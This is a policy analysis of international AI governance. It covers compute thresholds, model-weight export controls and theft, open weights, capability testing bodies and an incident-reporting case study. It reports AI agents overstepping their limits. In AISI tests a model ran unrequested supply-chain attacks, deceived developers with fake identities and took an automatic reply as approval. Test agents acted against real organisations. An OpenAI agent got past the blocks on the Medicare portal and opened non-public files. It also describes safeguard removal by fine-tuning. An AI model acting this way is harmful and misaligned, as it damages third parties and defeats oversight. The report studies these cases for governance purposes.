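The United States has meanwhile built a coalition that Russia cannot block. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first summit without signing its declaration. By June 2026 ten more countries had joined. That month nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration promising to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The second declaration is some evidence that Pax Silica has no safety mandate.

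On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and promise to set up working groups, according to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The five proposed groups include one on supply chains and one on the security and resilience of AI. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign a week later, but no confirmation had appeared by early December.

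Pax Silica is a useful forum because four of its ten signatories (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) are outside Wassenaar, and they include two of the places where governments most fear that chips will be diverted to China. But the signatories agreed only to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each still issues its own licences. The day after the ceremony, BIS released the rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore and, with exceptions for approved companies, to the UAE. According to Holland & Knight, the same rule excludes Israeli chip designers from "authorized" status. This suggests that membership gives these countries no say in American controls.

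The declaration does not name China. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, when asked about the declaration, said there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI. China's exclusion is deliberate, so it belongs in the coverage grid with the gaps that states have chosen.

In December 2022, China began a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American chip controls. WTO rules generally forbid limits on exports, but Article XXI of its main treaty on goods excuses measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security interests, if they concern nuclear material or military supplies, or if the member takes them during a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each state judges for itself whether this exception applies. However,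 in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that panels may check whether there is an emergency. A government that loses can still leave the ruling unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019.

Even a fully functioning WTO would be of limited use to the drafters of an AI agreement, because it can find that a government should lift an export control but cannot require a government to impose one. If the agreement restricted chip sales to countries that had not joined, the drafters would need to consider whether Article XXI protected the restriction.

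### Checking one training run

Suppose a developer rents all 10,000 chips in Malaysia for 90 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This run passes that threshold on its 29th day. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but if it plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the run will pass it.

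Under the executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, developers had to report only training runs above 10^26 operations, so the same run would not have been reportable. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds than national laws do, some as low as 10^21. They also report a dispute over whether to count only the main training or later refinement as well. Most of the researchers they cite see a threshold as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look, not as proof that those models are dangerous.

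The American limit on renting restricts how much computing power a customer can reach at one time, while the European threshold counts the total calculation over a whole training run. A Chinese company could rent 750 chips of this kind, exactly at the American limit, and run them at 40 per cent of capacity. It would pass the European threshold after about 13 months without its supplier needing a licence under the data-centre rule.

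To check the developer's figure, an inspector would need six facts.

| Fact | Where the evidence is | Who collects it internationally |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the data centre has | Sales records, import papers, serial numbers | Nobody; customs statistics give only broad totals |
| How fast the chips are, and what number format the run used | Data sheets for the speed, the training code for the format | Nobody, though the data sheets are public |
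| How much of their capacity the run used | The operator's logs | Nobody |
| How long the run lasted | The logs, checked against an electricity meter | Nobody; energy statistics do not show single runs |
| Whether all the calculation went into one model | The developer's records | The European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Who the customer was | The data centre's contracts | Nobody; BIS can learn it through sellers |

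If 10,000 chips run for 90 days, the total stays below 10^25 operations only if the developer uses less than 13 per cent of their capacity, which is unlikely given the expense. An inspector who had counted the chips and knew the dates could therefore be fairly sure that the run had passed 10^25 without seeing the logs. With 3,000 chips, the inspector would need the logs, because the run would come to 0.93 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent of capacity and 1.05 × 10^25 at 45 per cent. The number format also affects the total, because chips of this kind can typically perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

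The World Customs Organization maintains the Harmonized System, a set of six-digit codes that nearly all trading countries use to classify goods. Customs authorities record imported chips under these codes, but the codes are too broad to count AI chips. One code covers processors and controllers of every kind, including those in phones and washing machines, and AI chips that arrive inside servers come under the codes for computers. Customs figures might show that Malaysia had bought many servers, but not that 10,000 AI chips had gone to one building.

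The World Customs Organization's members already classify goods, so they could create a separate code for AI chips. This would be one of the easiest improvements to make, although the codes are revised only every few years and the next edition takes effect in 2028. A separate code would not stop smugglers who falsify their declarations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with false shipping papers. At around $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for about half of the data centre in the example.

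Electricity use is harder to hide. With cooling, 10,000 chips of this kind draw something like 14 megawatts and use about 30 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. The International Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries founded to deal with oil shortages, collects national energy statistics and publishes estimates of how much electricity data centres use. But the national statistics group data centres with shops and offices and do not identify individual buildings. The EU requires the owners of all but small data centres to report their energy use every year. But an annual total does not show whether the electricity went to a training run or to answering users' questions, and the requirement does not apply in Malaysia.

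Governments and companies already hold nearly all the facts in the table, but no international body has the right to ask for them.

### Sending weights abroad

A trained model is a file, and which law applies depends on whether the developer sends a copy abroad, someone steals it, or the developer publishes it.

A company that wants to run its model from a data centre in Japan may need an export licence, because export law has long covered *intangible* transfers. Emailing a blueprint for a controlled machine, for example, needs a licence just as posting it would. Whether the company needs one depends on what counts as controlled technology. Export controls cover technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, according to the general notes to the Wassenaar list, which Global Affairs Canada reproduces in its guide. "Required" refers only to the part of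 the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the performance that got the item listed.

The weights of a model trained specifically to tune advanced lithography machines might pass that test, but those of a general-purpose model would not, even if it could help an engineer more. Wassenaar's members could add a separate entry for weights, as they have done for other kinds of software, but all 42 would again have to agree.

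In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States acted alone to control model weights. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says that companies had until 15 May to comply, and that BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. BIS never enforced the control, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked. The training run in Malaysia could not have tested it either, because it used only a third of the operations needed to reach the threshold.

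In June 2026, while the weights control was dormant, a separate US government directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for 18 days. Accascina described this as a use of export controls.

The directive is the clearest case so far of a government using such powers on a finished model. It worked quickly because the models ran on servers whose owner had to obey American law. No international body had to approve the decision, and none could hear a complaint from the European customers who lost the service. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the government could have shut down the company's own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

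### Stealing weights

Two cybercrime treaties apply when someone breaks into a computer system to steal model weights. One is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan but not China, Russia or India. Its parties must make it a crime to enter a computer system without the right to do so, be able to order companies to preserve data quickly, and staff a contact point around the clock. If someone in Romania broke into a Californian developer's servers, American investigators could have the Romanian police secure the logs the same night and could later ask for the suspect's extradition.

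The UN General Assembly adopted a second convention, with similar offences, in December 2024. China and Russia were among the states that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It could eventually connect police forces that the Budapest Convention does not, but security researchers fear that governments might use its broad offences against people who test systems in good faith, whose work AI safety needs.

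Both treaties help police catch people who steal model weights, but neither requires developers to secure the weights. They also cover theft by outsiders better than theft by insiders. An engineer with permission to open the weights file may commit no "illegal access" by opening it, and whether copying it onto a drive is a crime may depend on national trade secret law. Police also can't retrieve every copy of a stolen file, whereas they might recover a stolen chip.

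If the thief works for a foreign government, police cooperation will probably fail, since that government is unlikely to hand over its own officer. The theft then becomes a diplomatic matter between states. Since March 2026 the UN has had a permanent forum for such matters, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism for short. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* lists the forum's subjects as threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries that lack expertise.

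The theft of weights clearly falls under "threats", so the Global Mechanism could already discuss it. Its members also inherited a directory of national contact points, which a government could use to warn others. But the norms for states' behaviour online are voluntary, and the forum cannot investigate a theft or identify who was responsible. In the grid, it gets an entry for emergencies and a weak one for setting rules.

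The San Francisco Declaration is more relevant. According to Tseng, it defines sensitive technologies, which include software and knowledge, partly by the advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from their "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition". Model weights fit this definition very well. The working group on security could draw up common standards for storing weights, but a developer would have to follow them only if its own government made them law.

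The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to adequately protect the models, and the hardware they run on, against cyberattack. The European Commission is the only body above the national level with binding authority over how companies protect model weights, and it has related powers to test models.

### Publishing weights

Export controls almost entirely stop applying when a company publishes its model. The lists exempt technology "in the public domain", which roughly means technology that people may share without restriction. The EU's list (2025) includes this exemption even in its note on nuclear technology. There are good reasons for the exemption, since without it a scientist might need a licence to publish a paper, and an official would have to decide what foreigners may read in a library.

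If governments ever added advanced models to export control lists, the exemption for published information could favour companies that publish their weights over those that sell them privately, as with the Australia Group's controls. The American rule of 2025 made the same distinction and did not restrict published weights.

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

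The Act also does little to regulate people who alter a published model. They take on the developer's duties only if the change is substantial, which the Commission's guidelines measure mainly by the compute used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the most dangerous changes need hardly any compute. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards for less than 20 cents by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little further, on ten harmful examples.

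That experiment is central to the case for restricting open weights. A developer may spend months training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and anyone who downloads it can undo that work in an afternoon. Nobody can then monitor how that person uses the model or switch it off. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which opposes restriction, argues that closed models share this weakness, because Qi and colleagues also undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. This is true, but the company that runs such a service can inspect the customer's examples, test the altered model and close the account. The publisher of an open model can do none of these things, so the argument narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't eliminate it.

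The case against restricting the publication of model weights rests largely on unequal access to computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found that only 39 countries host public cloud centres and that 30 of them offer AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. A university in Ghana cannot train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one, adapt it to local languages, and keep its data at home. If governments banned the publication of weights, the university would have to rent a model from a foreign company. The 18 days in June 2026 gave people outside the United States a reason to worry about relying on foreign companies for models.

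Supporters of restriction can answer that hardly anyone proposes to ban every open model. A rule could cover only those that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and leave the university its translation model. Somebody would have to decide which models the rule covers, though, and poorer countries suspect that governments with leading AI companies would decide in a way that suited those companies. An international body might be more trusted, but none has a mandate to decide when weights are too dangerous to publish.

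*The Open-Weight Paradox* also argues that restriction moves AI use out of sight, into smuggled chips, unapproved software and foreign services. Its evidence is mostly about chips and public chatbots rather than model weights. The chatbot evidence is a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. Better support comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published a strong reasoning model in January 2025 despite American chip controls. If one government forbids publication, developers elsewhere may carry on. That is a serious objection to a national ban, but it supports an international one if the main producers of open models could be persuaded to join.

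*The Open-Weight Paradox* favors leaving weights open and building checks into the chips, which would record large training runs and limit what unregistered machines could do. This might work for training a new leading model, which takes thousands of chips for months, but it is much less promising against fine-tuning. Britain's AI Security Institute found that fine-tuning for a few minutes on a few dozen examples is enough to remove safeguards. A limit low enough to prevent that would also block a student's coursework.

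## Which bodies cover dangerous-capability evaluation

An inspector who counted every chip in the Malaysian data centre could estimate how much computation went into a model, but someone would still have to test whether the model could break into a power company's network. More organisations work on dangerous capabilities than on compute or model weights, but the European Commission is the only one above the national level that can make a developer cooperate.

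Testing a model involves five jobs, and different bodies do them with different legal powers.

| Job | Who does it now | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test | Developers, private testers and national institutes; an international network and the standards bodies work on common methods | None needed |
| Obtain access to the model | National institutes; the European Commission | The British and American institutes need the developer's consent; the Commission can demand access to models on the EU market |
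| Run the test | Developers, institutes and the testers they hire | The EU's AI Act obliges developers to test models with systemic risk |
| Judge the result | Mostly the developer, against thresholds it set itself | The Commission can reach its own judgement under the AI Act |
| Act on it | Mostly the developer | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU and fine its developer |

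### Writing the test

Anyone may write a test, but small choices in its design can change the result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the science ministry, publishes much of its work on test design and has found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power during the test. Testers also need skill at *elicitation*, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. Two institutes with different budgets and skills could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

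Governments compare methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK coordinates the work, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The network is not based on a treaty, and its members take part as national agencies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses it.

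In July 2026 the network published a guide for independent testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring all models by the same rules, but lets testers vary the prompts to find the most each model can do. The advice is sensible, but it covers only tests that others have already written and that a computer can grade. It leaves out AI agents doing long tasks, attempts to defeat safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people, such as the virology trial with novices. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. There is therefore still no agreed method for finding out most of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model, though the network may publish more guides.

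The network's members have also run tests together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades.

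They found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that tested only in English could therefore pass a model that was unsafe in Telugu. The automatic grader's reliability also varied, and some literal translations lost the point of the original question. The exercise measured safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, and it mainly produced advice on translating and grading tests. Neither the members nor the developers had to do anything about the two models.

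A later exercise on AI agents, in 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Its purpose was again to improve evaluation methods, not to decide whether a model was safe. The participants AISI names do not include the United States, where companies build most of the leading closed models.

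The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. The United States and China both take part, so it is one of the few places where their experts already agree on texts about AI. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not what its models can do.

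The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency to which nearly every state belongs, also writes standards, which it calls recommendations. But it covers telecommunications, and a resolution on AI that its members adopted in 2022 concerned using AI with telecommunications. It could more easily standardise how networks exchange warnings about a rogue AI agent than write a test of whether an AI model can help someone make nerve agents.

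Standards from all three bodies are voluntary until a government or a contract makes them compulsory. They carry some extra weight because WTO rules on technical barriers to trade generally require governments to base product regulations on any relevant international standards. However, those rules cover goods, and it is debatable whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as a good.

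### Getting access

Because AISI and CAISI test closed models under voluntary agreements, a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline or offer only limited access.

What evaluators find depends heavily on how much access they have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, so CAISI's team understood the system before attacking the released version. The team found two unknown flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the team could take control of the user's session about half the time. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had much less chance of finding this.

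If a developer has published a model's weights, testers don't need anyone's consent, so any government with enough chips could evaluate the model. AISI tested the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, together with CAISI.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states. The AI Act lets it request access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or "further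 appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to cover a version with the safeguards switched off.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros.

The Commission's power over a model depends on whether the model is on the EU market. The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on sale. A model that a company uses only internally counts as on the market in some circumstances, such as when the company relies on it to provide a service to others in the EU. A company that used its best model only for research in California and sold Europeans a weaker one would have a good argument that the Commission could test only the weaker one.

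### Running the test

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, show how much an institute can learn through voluntary access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise that AISI gave the model before its public release. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

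GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack.

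The experiment was run in simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. AISI thinks its main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The figures therefore don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would attack a real company. But the comparison with the older models is worrying, because the rate rose from one model to the next.

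On 1 December 2026 AISI published a capability test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately building in a route for attackers. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million *tokens* (the pieces of text that models read and write) and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded at least half of these successful runs as failures.

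The network had no human or AI defenders, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections because it didn't work in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A foreign government that saw only the headline result could easily overestimate the danger, so testers need to share these details with their scores.

Running such tests is itself dangerous. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that during a routine cyber test with open internet access, AI agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in that incident, and has since tightened the security of its tests. An agent that escapes from a test in London can damage a company in Brazil, but no international body licenses or inspects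 government laboratories that test AI.

### Judging the result and acting on it

For most leading models, the developer decides how much danger is too much, using thresholds it wrote itself. OpenAI, for example, concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level for cyber risk. The model had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI then decided which safeguards it needed before releasing the model.

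No British law required OpenAI to act on AISI's findings about the supply-chain attacks. AISI published them on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model. The American government can restrict a model by other means, as it did with an Anthropic model in June, but no published rule requires it to do so because of a test by AISI or CAISI.

The Zero Energy result led to advice but no orders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design of the simulated network, told organisations that might be attacked to revisit their risk assessments. The advice included no requests to OpenAI. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

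In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it and reduce the risks found. If the Commission decides that the developer has not done enough, it can require further safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that disobeys. The Commission does not have to use these powers whenever a test goes badly, and an order would apply only within the EU, so the same model could stay on sale in Canada.

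The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI but does no testing. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The members serve as individuals and write an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Military uses are outside the panel's remit. If several institutes found that models had attacked targets nobody had authorised, the panel could report this, and governments with no institute of their own might believe it more readily than they would believe the British or American government. But the panel relies on what others publish, and nobody has to act on its conclusions.

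Since April 2025, the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct, including how they identify and test for risks. Companies take part voluntarily, and the OECD does not check their answers against the models, so its entry in the grid belongs under declarations, not testing. The answers are still useful for comparing what companies claim to do.

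### Whether one country's test counts in another

If AISI finds that a model is safe enough to release, the developer could send AISI's report to the European Commission as evidence, but the Commission would not have to accept it. The AI Act allows agreements under which foreign bodies certify products for the EU, but these cover high-risk uses, such as AI in medical devices, not general-purpose models.

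A bad result from a British test may be easier to use in the EU. The EU's panel of scientists could cite it in an alert to the Commission, which could then evaluate the model itself. The British test would give the Commission a reason to investigate but would have no legal force of its own.

*Mutual recognition* would go further, because governments would agree in advance to accept each other's tests. It would save developers from repeating the same test for every country and help countries that have no institute. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders issued a non-binding call in September 2026 that included access to trusted evaluation for countries across different regions.

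The OECD has run a system of this kind for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory tests a pesticide under the OECD's test guidelines and good laboratory practice rules, other members must accept the data. National inspectors check the laboratories. Some non-members, including India and Brazil, have also joined. Governments don't have to accept each other's decisions, so one can ban a pesticide that another allows, even when both rely on the same study. An AI agreement could likewise set shared rules for testing and let each country make its own decision about the model.

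About thirty countries also accept each other's security certificates for computer products, such as firewalls and smart cards, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have mostly limited this to basic levels of testing and to product types with agreed common requirements. For deeper tests, a government can still insist on its own. Dangerous-capability tests resemble these deeper tests, so governments will probably be slower to accept each other's.

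Models also change faster than pesticides. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to defeat Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and two-fifths of the money. A certificate for the first would have been misleading about the second. An agreement would therefore have to specify the exact version tested, the safeguards in place, the computing budget, and which updates require a new test. It would also need a way to check that the testers are competent and that their laboratories are secure, which can't be assumed after AISI's incident.

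A basis for a common standard already exists. According to the network's guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires tests to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure, both in the laboratory and in the real world. If AISI, CAISI and the Commission accepted these criteria for one kind of test, such as a graded set of cyber tasks, they could start recognising one another's data before agreeing on the rest.

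### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting, mostly by video, that produced a declaration called the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

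The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. This looks like a mistake, because the nine match the countries whose leaders attended. Japan's chief cabinet secretary said his government decided not to sign because no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The declaration remains open to new signatures, so the UK may have joined later, but the other lists from those two days name only six governments. Whether the UK signed matters for testing because it has one of the most active institutes.

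The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The declaration gives NAAIMES a role in making results more comparable. It also has clauses on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

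Companies commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control. Their promise to support independent testing applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test its models could keep this promise without changing anything, and one that refused a particular test could say the test was not appropriate.

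The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Under that wording, an authority could recognise a foreign standard, but the declaration does not oblige governments to accept each other's test results. Libnanews (2026) points out that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

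The Paris call is therefore most useful as a plan for the first job, writing the test, and for publishing results afterwards. It gives no one new power over the other jobs. The European Commission has such powers but was apparently not at the meeting, since Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that no official EU representatives were on the list of participants.

### Secrets and consent

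A sceptic might argue that international testing cannot get far because the most important tests depend on national secrets. Testers need to know how to design a nuclear weapon to check whether a model could help someone do it, and the governments that know how do not share that knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge, but it is unlikely to be able to share its questions with a country such as Kenya. Cyber testers may also use flaws that their governments would prefer to keep secret. Secrecy has a technical purpose too. The network's guide recommends keeping some questions private because a model that has seen them in training will score too well.

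The usual reply is that two institutes can agree on how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use and how to score it, while each keeps its own questions secret. This should work for running the tests, and chemical inspectors have long done something similar. The OPCW sends laboratories samples without revealing their contents, and relies on those that identify the chemicals correctly for its investigations. A network of AI institutes could test its members in the same way, using a model in which one of them had hidden a harmless skill. AISI has tried something related, an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting a model that deliberately underperforms.

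The reply is weaker on how other governments would judge the result. If CAISI announced that a model had passed a secret nuclear-risk test, they would know that CAISI was competent but could not check the finding. They might accept that from an ally, but would be less likely to if the United States wanted the model released for commercial reasons.

Shared testing methods also don't give an institute access to the models it wants to test. For closed models, only the developer can grant access, unless a law requires it. British and American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and test them without Beijing's permission, but Chinese testers could at best examine GPT-6 Astra through an ordinary account with the safeguards on. Even if China adopted the same methods, it would have to take Western results about Western models on trust.

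## Finding the gaps and overlaps in two cases

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company told the government nearly three months later. The damage was small, but the incident is useful for finding gaps because most of its dates are public. The second case is hypothetical and concerns a published model that helps people make a toxin.

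### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agent tried a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the access was unauthorised and that it should have responded better. Neither the company nor the government has reported any sign that the agent saw patients' records.

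In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to build a timeline in Australian Eastern time. All the dates below except the last come from that timeline.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
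| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 5.26 pm | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the cyber intelligence agency, learns of the incident; the portal goes offline at 6 pm | 88 |
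| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

The email came 83 days after the break-in, or 84 if the break-in is dated in American time and the email in Australian time. OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 of those days. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

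A reporting deadline could have shortened only those 29 days. To shorten the 54 days before them, somebody would have had to make OpenAI monitor its agents more closely while they ran. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could still have exploited it.

The early reports were also wrong in places. OpenAI first said by email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but later stated that the agent had done so, according to Anews. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the agents' visits to three other Australian sites "entirely normal". OpenAI later included all three agencies in its apology for unauthorised access. A reporting rule therefore needs to require corrections as well as a prompt first notice.

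### Who had a duty, column by column

No international or Australian rule set out how OpenAI should keep an agent in training out of other people's computers. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), the evaluation specialist Rebecca Johnson says, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models."

No authority had a clear right to be told, either. Australian law requires businesses to report ransomware payments and operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems, but it did not require a foreign developer to report what its agent had done to somebody else. California, where OpenAI is based, has required large developers to report certain safety incidents since January 2026. But they have to report losing control of a model only if the model causes death or injury.

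In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, meaning that a report is incomplete without them, but no developer has to file a report. The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching the news, so it normally learns of them after journalists do. The AI Incident Database, a private register, lists the Medicare break-in as incident 1707 on its *government of australia* page.

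Under the inspection column, ASD could examine the Australian server but needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn what had happened in San Francisco. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime might have helped, because Australia and the United States both belong to it and Australian police could have asked the Americans to preserve OpenAI's logs. But according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The convention also defines illegal access as intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access.

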